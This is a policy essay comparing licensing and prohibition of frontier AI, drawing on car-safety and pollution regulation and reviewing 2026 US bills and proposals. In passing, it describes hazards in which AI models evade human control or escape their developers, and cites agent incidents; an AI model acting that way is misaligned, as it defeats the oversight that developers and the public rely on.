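# Whether licensing of frontier AI can specify adequate safeguards, compared with prohibition

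## Banning, licensing and the parts of a safety rule

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments that fear what these models could do can, broadly, either ban them or permit them on condition that the developer has safeguards in place. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to keep a model from causing serious harm. Conditional permission, usually called licensing, works only if someone can say what the safeguards must achieve and check that they achieve it. Regulators of cars, food, chemicals and aircraft have struggled with this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their experience.

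### Frontier models and the harms in question

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of frontier models as the most capable foundation models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) lists the abilities that would make such a model dangerous: giving substantial help to someone seeking weapons of mass destruction, exploiting holes in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale, and evading human control. The debate about licences and bans is mostly about weapons assistance, cyberattack and loss of control.

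A statute needs a sharper boundary than "most capable". Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Computation is easy to measure, but Anderljung and Korinek point out that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) adds that developers now get large gains from methods they apply after the main training run and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers, so a rule tied to training scale alone is likely to be incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues accept an imperfect metric because a law has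 to define whom it covers, but they ask that governments be able to replace the metric as well as raise the threshold.

A safety rule that takes effect only at the point of sale would miss part of the danger from frontier AI. An unsold car hurts very few people, but a developer can use a frontier model internally for programming or research months before any customer sees it. During that time, thieves can copy the model, or it can escape the developer's control. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI in the United States along the lines of aircraft certification, puts unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the firm, first among the obstacles to such a scheme. It recommends that regulators begin their checks before training and continue them after release.

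### Two regimes on one scale

A prohibition makes an activity unlawful, whatever safeguards accompany it, until the authorities lift the ban. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, liken a complete ban to a roadblock or a "do not enter" sign, and cite Italy, whose data protection regulators at first prohibited ChatGPT. Licensing, or conditional permission, makes the activity lawful once stated conditions are met, and a regulator usually judges whether they are met before the activity starts.

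Bans and licensing laws can overlap. Most people who want a ban on the most advanced AI do not want it to last forever. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, for example, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A ban's lifting condition is what must be true before the ban ends. A licensing law can refuse by default, as one bill now pending in the US Congress would, so that nobody may release a model until the regulator approves it. If no developer can yet show what the licence requires, such a law forbids the same models as a ban.

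A ban with conditions for lifting it still differs from licensing in who has to act and what has to be shown. A legislature or a group of treaty partners must decide to end a ban, and a developer cannot end it alone, however good its evidence. Under licensing, the developer applies and the regulator has to answer, so every application is another chance of approval, including mistaken approval. The applicant has to show that its particular model meets the conditions. The conditions for lifting a ban usually concern the whole field, so someone has to show that models of this class can be safe at all, and it may not be clear whose job that is.

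A more permissive regime would make every model lawful unless the regulator proves it unsafe. Anderljung and Korinek reject this approach for frontier AI, arguing that the risks are high and that industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator. For the riskiest systems, they suggest that developers present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator would probe the evidence and decide what risk is acceptable.

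What a developer must do to get a licence depends almost entirely on the conditions attached to it. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a study of rules for high-hazard industries, treats permits and licences as a way to secure compliance, separate from the design of the rules that the permit-holder has to obey. If a statute requires only that a model be "safe", a cautious agency could make licensing close to a ban, while a lenient one could require little more than registration.

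### What a condition has to specify

A condition precise enough for a firm to meet and an inspector to check has three parts: a hazard, a measurement produced by a specified test, and a level that the measurement must reach or stay below.

The US frontal crash test for cars illustrates each part of a safety rule. The purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* pursues this partly by limiting the forces and accelerations that instruments record on dummies in test crashes. The hazard is the blow people suffer when a car hits something head-on and they keep moving into the steering wheel or windscreen. The measurement, for much of the 1990s, involved driving a car into a rigid barrier with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in the front seat. The level consists of the crash speed, then up to 30 miles per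 hour, and the permitted readings, such as 60 times the acceleration of gravity at the chest. Any of these parts can be wrong even if every manufacturer obeys the rule.

The first part of a safety rule is the hazard, and a test can miss a serious one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars in its own crash tests. The ratings have no legal force, but carmakers design for them. Its long-running frontal test crushed 40 percent of the car's width, and by 2012 virtually all cars did well in it. Yet about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars involved a smaller overlap, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In such a crash, a tree or another car hits only the front corner, often missing the frame rail that would absorb the impact.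 The institute's president told Claims Journal (2012) that nearly every new car also performed well in the government's tests, while more than 10,000 people a year died in frontal crashes.

When IIHS introduced a test for a kind of crash its earlier tests hadn't covered, only about 10 percent of cars earned a good rating and 40 percent rated poor. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and IIHS later found that drivers of good-rated models were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. But the new test covered only crashes on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that cars that protected the driver could leave the front passenger at risk, and the institute later added a passenger-side test.

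The measurement failed with worse consequences. An air bag has to inflate before the occupant's head arrives, so it bursts out with most force at the start, and anyone close to it takes the full blow. By April 2000 investigators had confirmed 158 deaths from air bags, 92 of them children, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, rewrote the test. The victims had all been close to the bag: infants in rear-facing seats, unbelted children thrown forward by braking, and drivers who sat near the wheel. A dummy of average male size in the normal position could not register that danger. Air bags were still saving far more people than they killed, an estimated 5,303 by March 2000, so the measurement did reflect real protection, but for too narrow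 a range of people. The new rule added dummies for a small woman, two ages of young child and an infant.

That repair was partial. Fortune (2025) reports that the standard dummy in the government's five-star ratings dates from 1978 and is modeled on a man's body, and that women are 73 percent more likely than men to be injured in a head-on crash. An NHTSA study found a significantly higher risk for women in 26 percent of 150 injury models, which suggests that the gap varies considerably with the crash and the injury.

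In 2000, nobody could say what the level should be. Safety and consumer groups wanted to keep the unbelted test at 30 miles per hour. Carmakers, air bag suppliers and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 because they feared the higher speed would force manufacturers back to more powerful bags. Federal law requires standards to be stated in objective terms, so NHTSA had to set a number. It chose 25 as an interim figure and planned several years of data collection. It thought a loss of protection in fast crashes was unlikely but could not rule it out.

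The term specification uncertainty covers these failures: not knowing which hazard to guard against, which measurement tracks it, or what level of protection is enough. They open a gap between compliance (doing what the rule or plan says) and adequacy (whether doing so makes the thing safe enough). Inspectors can find non-compliance, but inadequacy is harder to see. In the car case it came to light largely because crashes are frequent and governments record the deaths. NHTSA could check its first repairs by comparing deaths from air bags over the first 27 months on the road. There were 1.43 per million registered vehicles for the 1996 and 1997 models and 0.48 for the redesigned 1998 models, although changes in where children sat explain part of the fall.

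There are no past frontier AI catastrophes to count, and every part of a safety rule for frontier AI is in dispute. On the hazard, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a rule to protect, so rules about the model itself fall back on technical features such as size and are broad but shallow. Measurement is hardly more settled. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reads the EU's AI Act as assuming, without stating it, that every requirement has a metric that captures it accurately, and Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

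For the required level of performance, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that a system should do at least as well as a human in the same situation, because most human activities have no agreed performance metric. That standard suits driving or reading medical scans, but it is little use against weapons assistance, where people fear a model that matches a human expert.

### Kinds of rule

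Regulators have several ways to write a condition, and each leaves a different share of the specifying to the firm.

- A design mandate names the device or method: a car must have a seat belt at each front seat.
- A performance standard names a result and a test, and leaves the method open: the dummy's chest must not exceed a set acceleration when the car hits the barrier.
- A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that no available technology meets when the rule is made: the US Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from new cars before carmakers had the means to achieve them.
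- Approval regulation keeps a product off the market until its maker has proved what the law requires: an airliner's design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before airlines can fly it.
- Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it: an American meat plant must find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each and keep records.

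Real statutes mix these. The crash standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) includes requirements for both the seat belt and the dummy. The line between design and performance standards is also not always sharp. The Mercatus Center cites a court's remark that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from one requiring cars to have lights. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (2012) quotes the US Office of Management and Budget as saying that the label "performance standard" is misleading when firms can feasibly meet the standard in only one way.

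*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of which kind of rule suits which problem. It sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Management-based rules apply to planning, design mandates to what the firm does, and performance standards to what comes out. A performance standard is workable if the regulator can cheaply measure the harmful output or something closely correlated with it. A design mandate is workable if firms run similar operations and their technology stays stable, because one good method will then serve them all. Where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, neither works, and the case for management-based rules is strongest. The paper's example is food processing, where inspectors can't see microbes and each kind of plant works differently.

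Technology-forcing and approval are not separate categories on this grid. A technology-forcing rule is usually a performance standard set beyond what industry can currently do. Approval determines who must prove compliance and when, and *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists the burden of proving compliance among the features that can vary between performance standards. A licence for a frontier model could therefore require a named device, a test score or a risk plan.

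Coglianese and Crum favor management-based rules for AI. They argue that AI tools are too varied and change too fast for uniform designs or uniform tests, although a performance test still makes sense for a narrow product such as an AI-assisted car brake. They would require firms to look for possible harms, plan against them, and keep monitoring, with outside audits. They think this may often be the only practical option where harms are ill-defined or hidden.

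Their argument concerns AI as a whole, from film recommendations to delivery robots, and needs some adjustment for frontier AI. *Certified Safe* observes that few models reach dangerous capabilities, because the investment required is so large, and that their developers follow a fairly standard sequence of steps. Frontier AI may well be easier to regulate than food in one respect, because its firms are more alike. But it is much less stable over time, and its most important outputs are hard to measure, so it probably belongs in the same category as AI as a whole, though for a narrower reason.

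That placement raises a difficulty about what firms know. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government has a general understanding of its goal, and that firms can usually work out more easily than the government how to reach it. Management-based rules are meant to use that superior knowledge. A meat plant knows its own process, but developers of frontier models have large gaps in their knowledge, even though they know more than regulators do. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it performed when the user asked it to think step by step.

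## What current laws and bills require before a frontier model is released

No federal law in the United States yet requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws, which mostly hold developers to plans they write themselves, much as the EU's code of practice does. Federal oversight consists of an informal arrangement between the White House and the developers, and three serious bills were before Congress in December 2026. The useful questions about each are which models it covers, what a developer must show, what test the developer must use and what level it must meet, and who decides.

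### The White House reviews

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as voluntary. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but has not published it, and the government has reportedly held back releases on criteria it did not state. A September accord came with deadlines in December and January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

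Accounts differ on whether the administration's current approach is licensing. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise that approach, which implies that developers already need the government's consent. Roll Call described it as "voluntary". These descriptions could both be accurate, because a review that no statute punishes developers for skipping still works as a licence if no developer dares to release a model over the government's objection.

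Either way, the unpublished framework is a poor specification. It may be very precise, but nobody outside can tell which hazards it covers or what result counts as a pass, so a developer that has not yet been through a review can't design for it. Carmakers and safety groups could argue over 25 or 30 miles per hour in the US crash test because the number was public. A government could publish the hazards and perhaps the pass mark while keeping the test questions secret, since a published test of whether a model helps with weapons could itself help someone build one.

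According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for a fuller federal scheme the day after the executive order. The blueprint would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law and then override the states. It would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, its premier institution for evaluating frontier models.

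By September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable standards (ARI, 2026). The letter cites several whistleblower accounts and a summer of incidents involving AI agents. It does not specify what the standards should contain.

### Three bills in Congress

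According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026 according to Targeted News Service, is the bill that would create a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so release would be prohibited by default. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess a developer's safety practices, would carry out the evaluations, whereas the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) described independent monitors within AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions Schiff had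 heard.

An approval requirement sets when the decision is made and puts the burden of proof on the developer. It does not specify what evidence is enough for approval, so the outcome would depend on which tests the verifiers run and how much residual risk the regulator will accept.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do more of the work itself. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy is a Republican, which makes it the only one of the three with Republican backing. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including deployment within the company, which a rule applied only at release would miss. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could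 block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Under the draft, CAISI could also make a developer set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them, and enforce those limits. It could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as enough to ban fully automated AI research and development. A limit on growth is closer to a prohibition than to a licence, because even a developer with excellent safeguards would have to obey it. Limits on inputs such as computation are much easier to specify than limits on capability growth, because inputs can be counted. Measuring growth requires an agreed scale of capability, and a model might stand still on most tests while it becomes much better at one dangerous task.

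The draft's main weakness is the delay before most of it takes effect. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the draft's measures would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would first face most of its requirements in July 2028. Some delay is hard to avoid, since somebody has to write the standards and recruit evaluators who can judge frontier models. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely mainly on the emergency power, with few of the standards and evaluations needed to decide when to use it.

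Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on IVOs for evaluation and sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government could block a dangerous model without having specified how safe a model must be.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different kind of bill. The draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would impose a duty of care on AI firms, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Lawmakers don't have to name a test in advance, but a firm may learn what was reasonable only when a court rules on it, after the harm.

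### What the July FRONTIER text meant by "acceptable"

The revised FRONTIER Act replaces a bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version, which drops the July bill's override of state laws. The July bill is still worth reading closely because it was an attempt to define in statute how much safeguarding is enough.

Its coverage rules are exact. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The developer's duties then depend on its size over the previous 36 months:

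- Any developer of a frontier model publishes a report on each new model, before or when it deploys it, and reports serious safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, also writes and follows a public safety framework, and hires an auditor each year to check that it does.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, also retains an IVO to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

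Because a developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to be placed in a higher tier, a company that had spent $10 billion on a dangerous model but had not yet sold anything would fall in the lowest tier, unless an affiliate's revenue moved it up. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

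The hazard is also well specified. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that is already public does not count against a model, but information available only from other foundation models does not qualify as public. This exception is sensible because otherwise one careless developer's model could excuse every later model that gives out the same information.

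Like the early crash tests, the definition misses some harms even if developers comply fully. A model that stole $10 million from each of 200 companies in separate attacks would do $2 billion of damage, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

The text defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In effect, the safeguards are acceptable when the model's expected benefit, *B*, is greater than its expected catastrophic harm, *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place and *H* is the harm it would do.

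Suppose, for illustration, that a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. Under this definition, the safeguards are acceptable if they bring the chance of catastrophe below 2 percent. For a model with expected benefits of $2 billion, the limit is 0.2 percent, so the more useful model would be allowed a ten times higher chance of catastrophe. People accept this kind of cost-benefit reasoning for surgery, where the patient bears the risk and gets the benefit. With a frontier model, the developer and its customers would get much of the benefit, while the risk could fall on anyone, and the definition does not specify whose benefits count.

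The definition also does not require a developer to take cheap precautions once a model's risk is acceptable. The model in the example is acceptable at a risk of 1.9 percent, so the developer would not have to install a filter that cost $1 million and halved the risk, even though it would prevent $9.5 billion of expected harm.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows *p*, the chance of catastrophe. If competent assessors' estimates range from 0.1 to 10 percent, the same model with the same safeguards could pass or fail depending on whose estimate is used. The benefits are uncertain too, and the text provides no method for weighing lives against dollars or for deciding whether a model deserves credit for benefits that existing models already provide.

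Of the three parts of a safety rule, the July text specifies the hazard but not the measurement, and gives the level as a formula without numbers. An organisation applying to become an IVO would propose the measurements itself, in a plan setting out the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it intends to use. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would license the organisation after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. To make that finding honestly, the Under Secretary would already need to know which measurements track catastrophic risk. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on this, and allows 180 days for writing the licensing rules.

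Some people see the blank as the bill's best feature. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". This is a good way to avoid writing a bad test into law, a problem car regulators know well.

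But competition improves a product only if somebody can tell good from bad. Crash tests improved because tens of thousands of real crashes showed what they were missing. Catastrophes from AI would be rare even if safeguards were poor, so a careless verifier might have a spotless record for years. Developers can easily see which verifier is quickest and least demanding, and under the July text each developer hires its own IVO. The drafters evidently worried about this, because they required IVOs to show independence from the industry and ordered annual reports to Congress on whether IVOs remained independent. They also let the Under Secretary revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable mitigation. To use that power before a disaster, the Under Secretary would again need some way to measure adequacy without relying on the IVO.

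### Compliance, adequacy and what happens in a dispute

Under the July bill, a large developer's annual auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework. An IVO would check whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, but only at very large developers. A company in the middle tier could therefore set its own risk thresholds much too high and still pass every audit, as long as its framework met the federal minimum requirements.

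ARI's August 2026 blueprint explicitly separates compliance from adequacy and adds a rule that a dispute over adequacy halts work. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, which sets out ARI's general principles, also addresses both questions. It calls for independent assurance to confirm that standards are "effective and being followed", which should include checking compliance with the standards, the safety of particular systems, and a laboratory's general practices. ARI also wants a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment when a developer violates clear standards or when its system poses substantial risks to the public, so a developer that had obeyed every rule could still face a halt.

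The rule about disputes matters because honest experts will often disagree about whether safeguards are adequate. An auditor can usually settle a question of compliance by checking records, for example to see whether the company ran the test it promised in its plan. Judging adequacy requires a forecast about a system that even its makers understand poorly. A regime therefore needs a default for cases where experts disagree. ARI's default is to stop, which puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer.

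If disagreement about frontier models is as common as the state of the science suggests, ARI's rule could turn licensing into a near-prohibition, at least for the most capable models. Supporters of a ban would not mind that, but anyone who wants licensing to let some models through has to decide who can start a dispute and who can end it. If one dissenting assessor is enough to trigger the rule, that assessor has a veto, but if the regulator can overrule the dissent, the protection the rule gives the public is only as good as the regulator's judgment.

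ARI and Fathom also disagree about who should do the assessing. ARI says that a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist, so the government must do the assessing first and hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops. The SAFE AI Act is closer to ARI's position, while MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would depend on IVOs. ARI's position seems stronger for the next few years because a government evaluator does not need the developer's repeat business, although it has no more science to draw on than a private one.

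### Emergency powers and the case for keeping them narrow

The July FRONTIER text would have let a developer release a model without anyone's approval, but it would also have let the Commerce Secretary intervene during development or after release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, if the Secretary preliminarily determined that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting its development, deployment or internal use. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

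Each order would be a small, temporary prohibition. The Secretary would have to state the conditions for ending it, and end it once the developer had met them or the risk had passed. Many proposals for a general ban specify less about how the ban would end. But outside such an order, every model would be lawful until the government showed it to be dangerous. Anderljung and Korinek reject that arrangement for frontier AI.

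The trigger is also unclear. The text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This could let the Secretary act as soon as a model is capable enough to create the risk, even if any attack is years away, or it could require the disaster itself to be close. On the second reading, a model that could help design a pathogen might stay on the market until there were signs that somebody was using it for that.

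*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, points out that the government would see far more than it would have the power to act on. The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which do not require any harm to have occurred. For instance, a developer would have to report within 72 hours that a model had escaped its control, but the Secretary could not stop the model for that reason alone.

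Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed an even narrower power. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

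Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A law that grants one power can remove others, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. The July FRONTIER text had a similar clause, which made its emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic defended its draft as "sensible policies", but *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill after the criticism.

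The case for narrow federal powers is stronger than that episode might suggest. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the July bill as a way to protect the public from catastrophe while giving developers "clear rules of the road" and keeping the United States ahead in AI. This position reflects a reasonable fear of official discretion. If nobody can say what an adequate safeguard is, an official with a general power to refuse can do so for any reason, including a political one, and a court will have no standard for correcting the decision. The current White House reviews, with their unpublished framework, are a fair example of what supporters of narrow powers want to avoid. A power that requires a written finding about a named hazard and lapses after 90 days is much harder to abuse.

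Even under a narrow trigger, the Secretary would have to show how likely an event is, because the figures of 50 people and $1 billion specify only how bad it must be. A developer would struggle to supply the same unknown probability, *p*, under a licence. A narrow emergency power gives the task to the government instead, which must meet a deadline using evidence that comes mostly from the developer and from evaluators the developer may be paying, and the model stays on the market if that evidence is inconclusive.

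This is part of the reason for the dispute over state laws, because overriding them does the most harm when the federal standard that replaces them is still unspecified. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the July bill grew, to be the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written because it overrode state AI laws so broadly.

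| Regime or proposal | What it specifies | What it delegates or leaves open | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House reviews, 2026 | Federal review of new frontier models; external auditors by December 31 | Hazards, tests and pass marks, in an unpublished framework | Disputed: reviews are voluntary (Roll Call) or approval in effect (Hashim and colleagues) |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Evaluation, to IVOs | By withholding approval |
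| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing before internal or external deployment | Content of the standards and any limits on growth, to government | When a release seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders almost at once |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by IVOs | Level of safety: no binding federal standards | When a model is dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July (superseded) | Hazard; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Metrics, to IVOs; risk thresholds, to developers | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 or 90 days |
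| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Hazard and size of harm | Evaluation, to registered evaluators | On a foreseeable, imminent risk from a short list |
| ARI's blueprint | Separate checks of compliance and adequacy | Content of the standards, to government | A dispute over adequacy halts work |

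## Rules that name the safeguard

Most of the bills before Congress let an agency, a verifier or the developer decide which safeguards are adequate. Legislators could instead decide this themselves with a design mandate, a law that names the required safeguard. The manufacturer installs the device and an inspector checks that it is there, but nobody measures how well it works.

Rules that name the safeguard are very cheap to enforce. An inspector can see whether a car has seat belts without crashing it, and a manufacturer knows exactly what will satisfy the law before it spends any money. But the regulator is assuming that the device works and that nothing much better will appear while the rule is in force, and American regulators have been wrong about both.

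### Headlamps and lock-in

A sealed-beam headlamp combines the filament, reflector and lens in one glass unit, so a driver has to replace the whole unit when the lamp fails. American law required sealed beams from 1940 to 1983, according to Jalopnik's *Why Headlights Went From Warm And Yellow To Retina-Searing White*. Cars had two seven-inch lamps or, from 1957, four smaller ones. This uniformity made replacements easy to find, according to Jalopnik's *Why Did Automakers Switch From Sealed Beam Headlights?*

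European drivers got a brighter halogen bulb, the H1, in 1962. According to Citroënvie's *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns*, when the US government issued its first national car standards in 1968, it largely copied the existing norm for headlamps, although European firms already knew how to make better ones. American buyers could get halogen lamps on many 1979 models, but only in sealed units, described in *Halogen Sealed Beam Headlamps*, an engineering paper from that year. The H1 bulb stayed illegal in the United States until 1997.

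It is hard to say how many crashes the American rule caused, if any, because brighter lamps are not always safer and halogen bulbs also caused a lot of glare. But the rule clearly held back design. NHTSA's *FMVSS Interpretation* (1984) explains that the agency finally allowed replaceable bulbs to give manufacturers more freedom in shaping the front of the car.

Lock-in happens when a law keeps an industry on one technology after better ones appear. It is hard to escape because a manufacturer with a better lamp, for example, cannot sell it and so cannot build the record of use that might persuade the regulator to change the rule.

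Some design mandates are also hard to spot. In June 1977 a NHTSA official wrote that the federal lighting standard did not specifically require sealed beams. NHTSA later corrected him. The standard's own text did not require them, but it incorporated two engineering standards from the 1960s that did.

### The seat-belt interlock

American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but few people wore them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts how NHTSA tried to get more people to wear them, first with a buzzer and warning light, which drivers defeated by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them. From August 15, 1973, NHTSA required an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The agency meant it as a stopgap until air bags or automatic belts were ready.

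The board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock and about 50 percent with a buzzer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car, but the study could not measure how many would do so because people seldom rewire rental cars.

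Early observations in six urban areas found 59 percent of drivers belted in 1974 models, which had the interlock, against 28 percent in 1973 models with only a buzzer. Owners then learned to disconnect the interlock, and a later survey reported by Automotive Fleet found belt use of 29.2 percent in the 1974 models. After numerous complaints, Congress abolished the requirement in 1974, about a year after it took effect. According to the Transportation Research Board, Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring another interlock or a continuous buzzer lasting more than eight seconds.

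NHTSA then required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. Researchers watched drivers leave a rental lot at Phoenix airport and found that 13.1 percent of those with the new reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder. The requirement was still in force in 2004, so for almost thirty years carmakers complied with the law by fitting a device that had no measurable effect on belt use.

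Seat belts cut the risk of death for people in the front of a car by about 45 percent, and the interlock worked while it was connected. But NHTSA wrongly assumed that owners would leave it connected, which a trial in privately owned cars would probably have disproved.

### Scrubbers

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. A plant could meet that limit by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust, or by burning low-sulfur coal, much of which came from the West.

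The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 also required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise produce, however clean the coal was. EPA's 1979 rule set this at 90 percent, or as little as 70 percent for plants that kept their emissions below 0.6 pounds. The rule did not name a device, but EPA (1977) had described scrubbers as the only widely available process with high removal efficiency.

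The sulfur content of American coal varied about tenfold, so untreated emissions ranged from roughly 1 to 10 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu. A new plant could legally burn the dirtiest coal if it scrubbed out 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, which would bring its emissions down to 1 pound. A new plant that burned the cleanest coal without a scrubber was illegal, even though it would also emit 1 pound.

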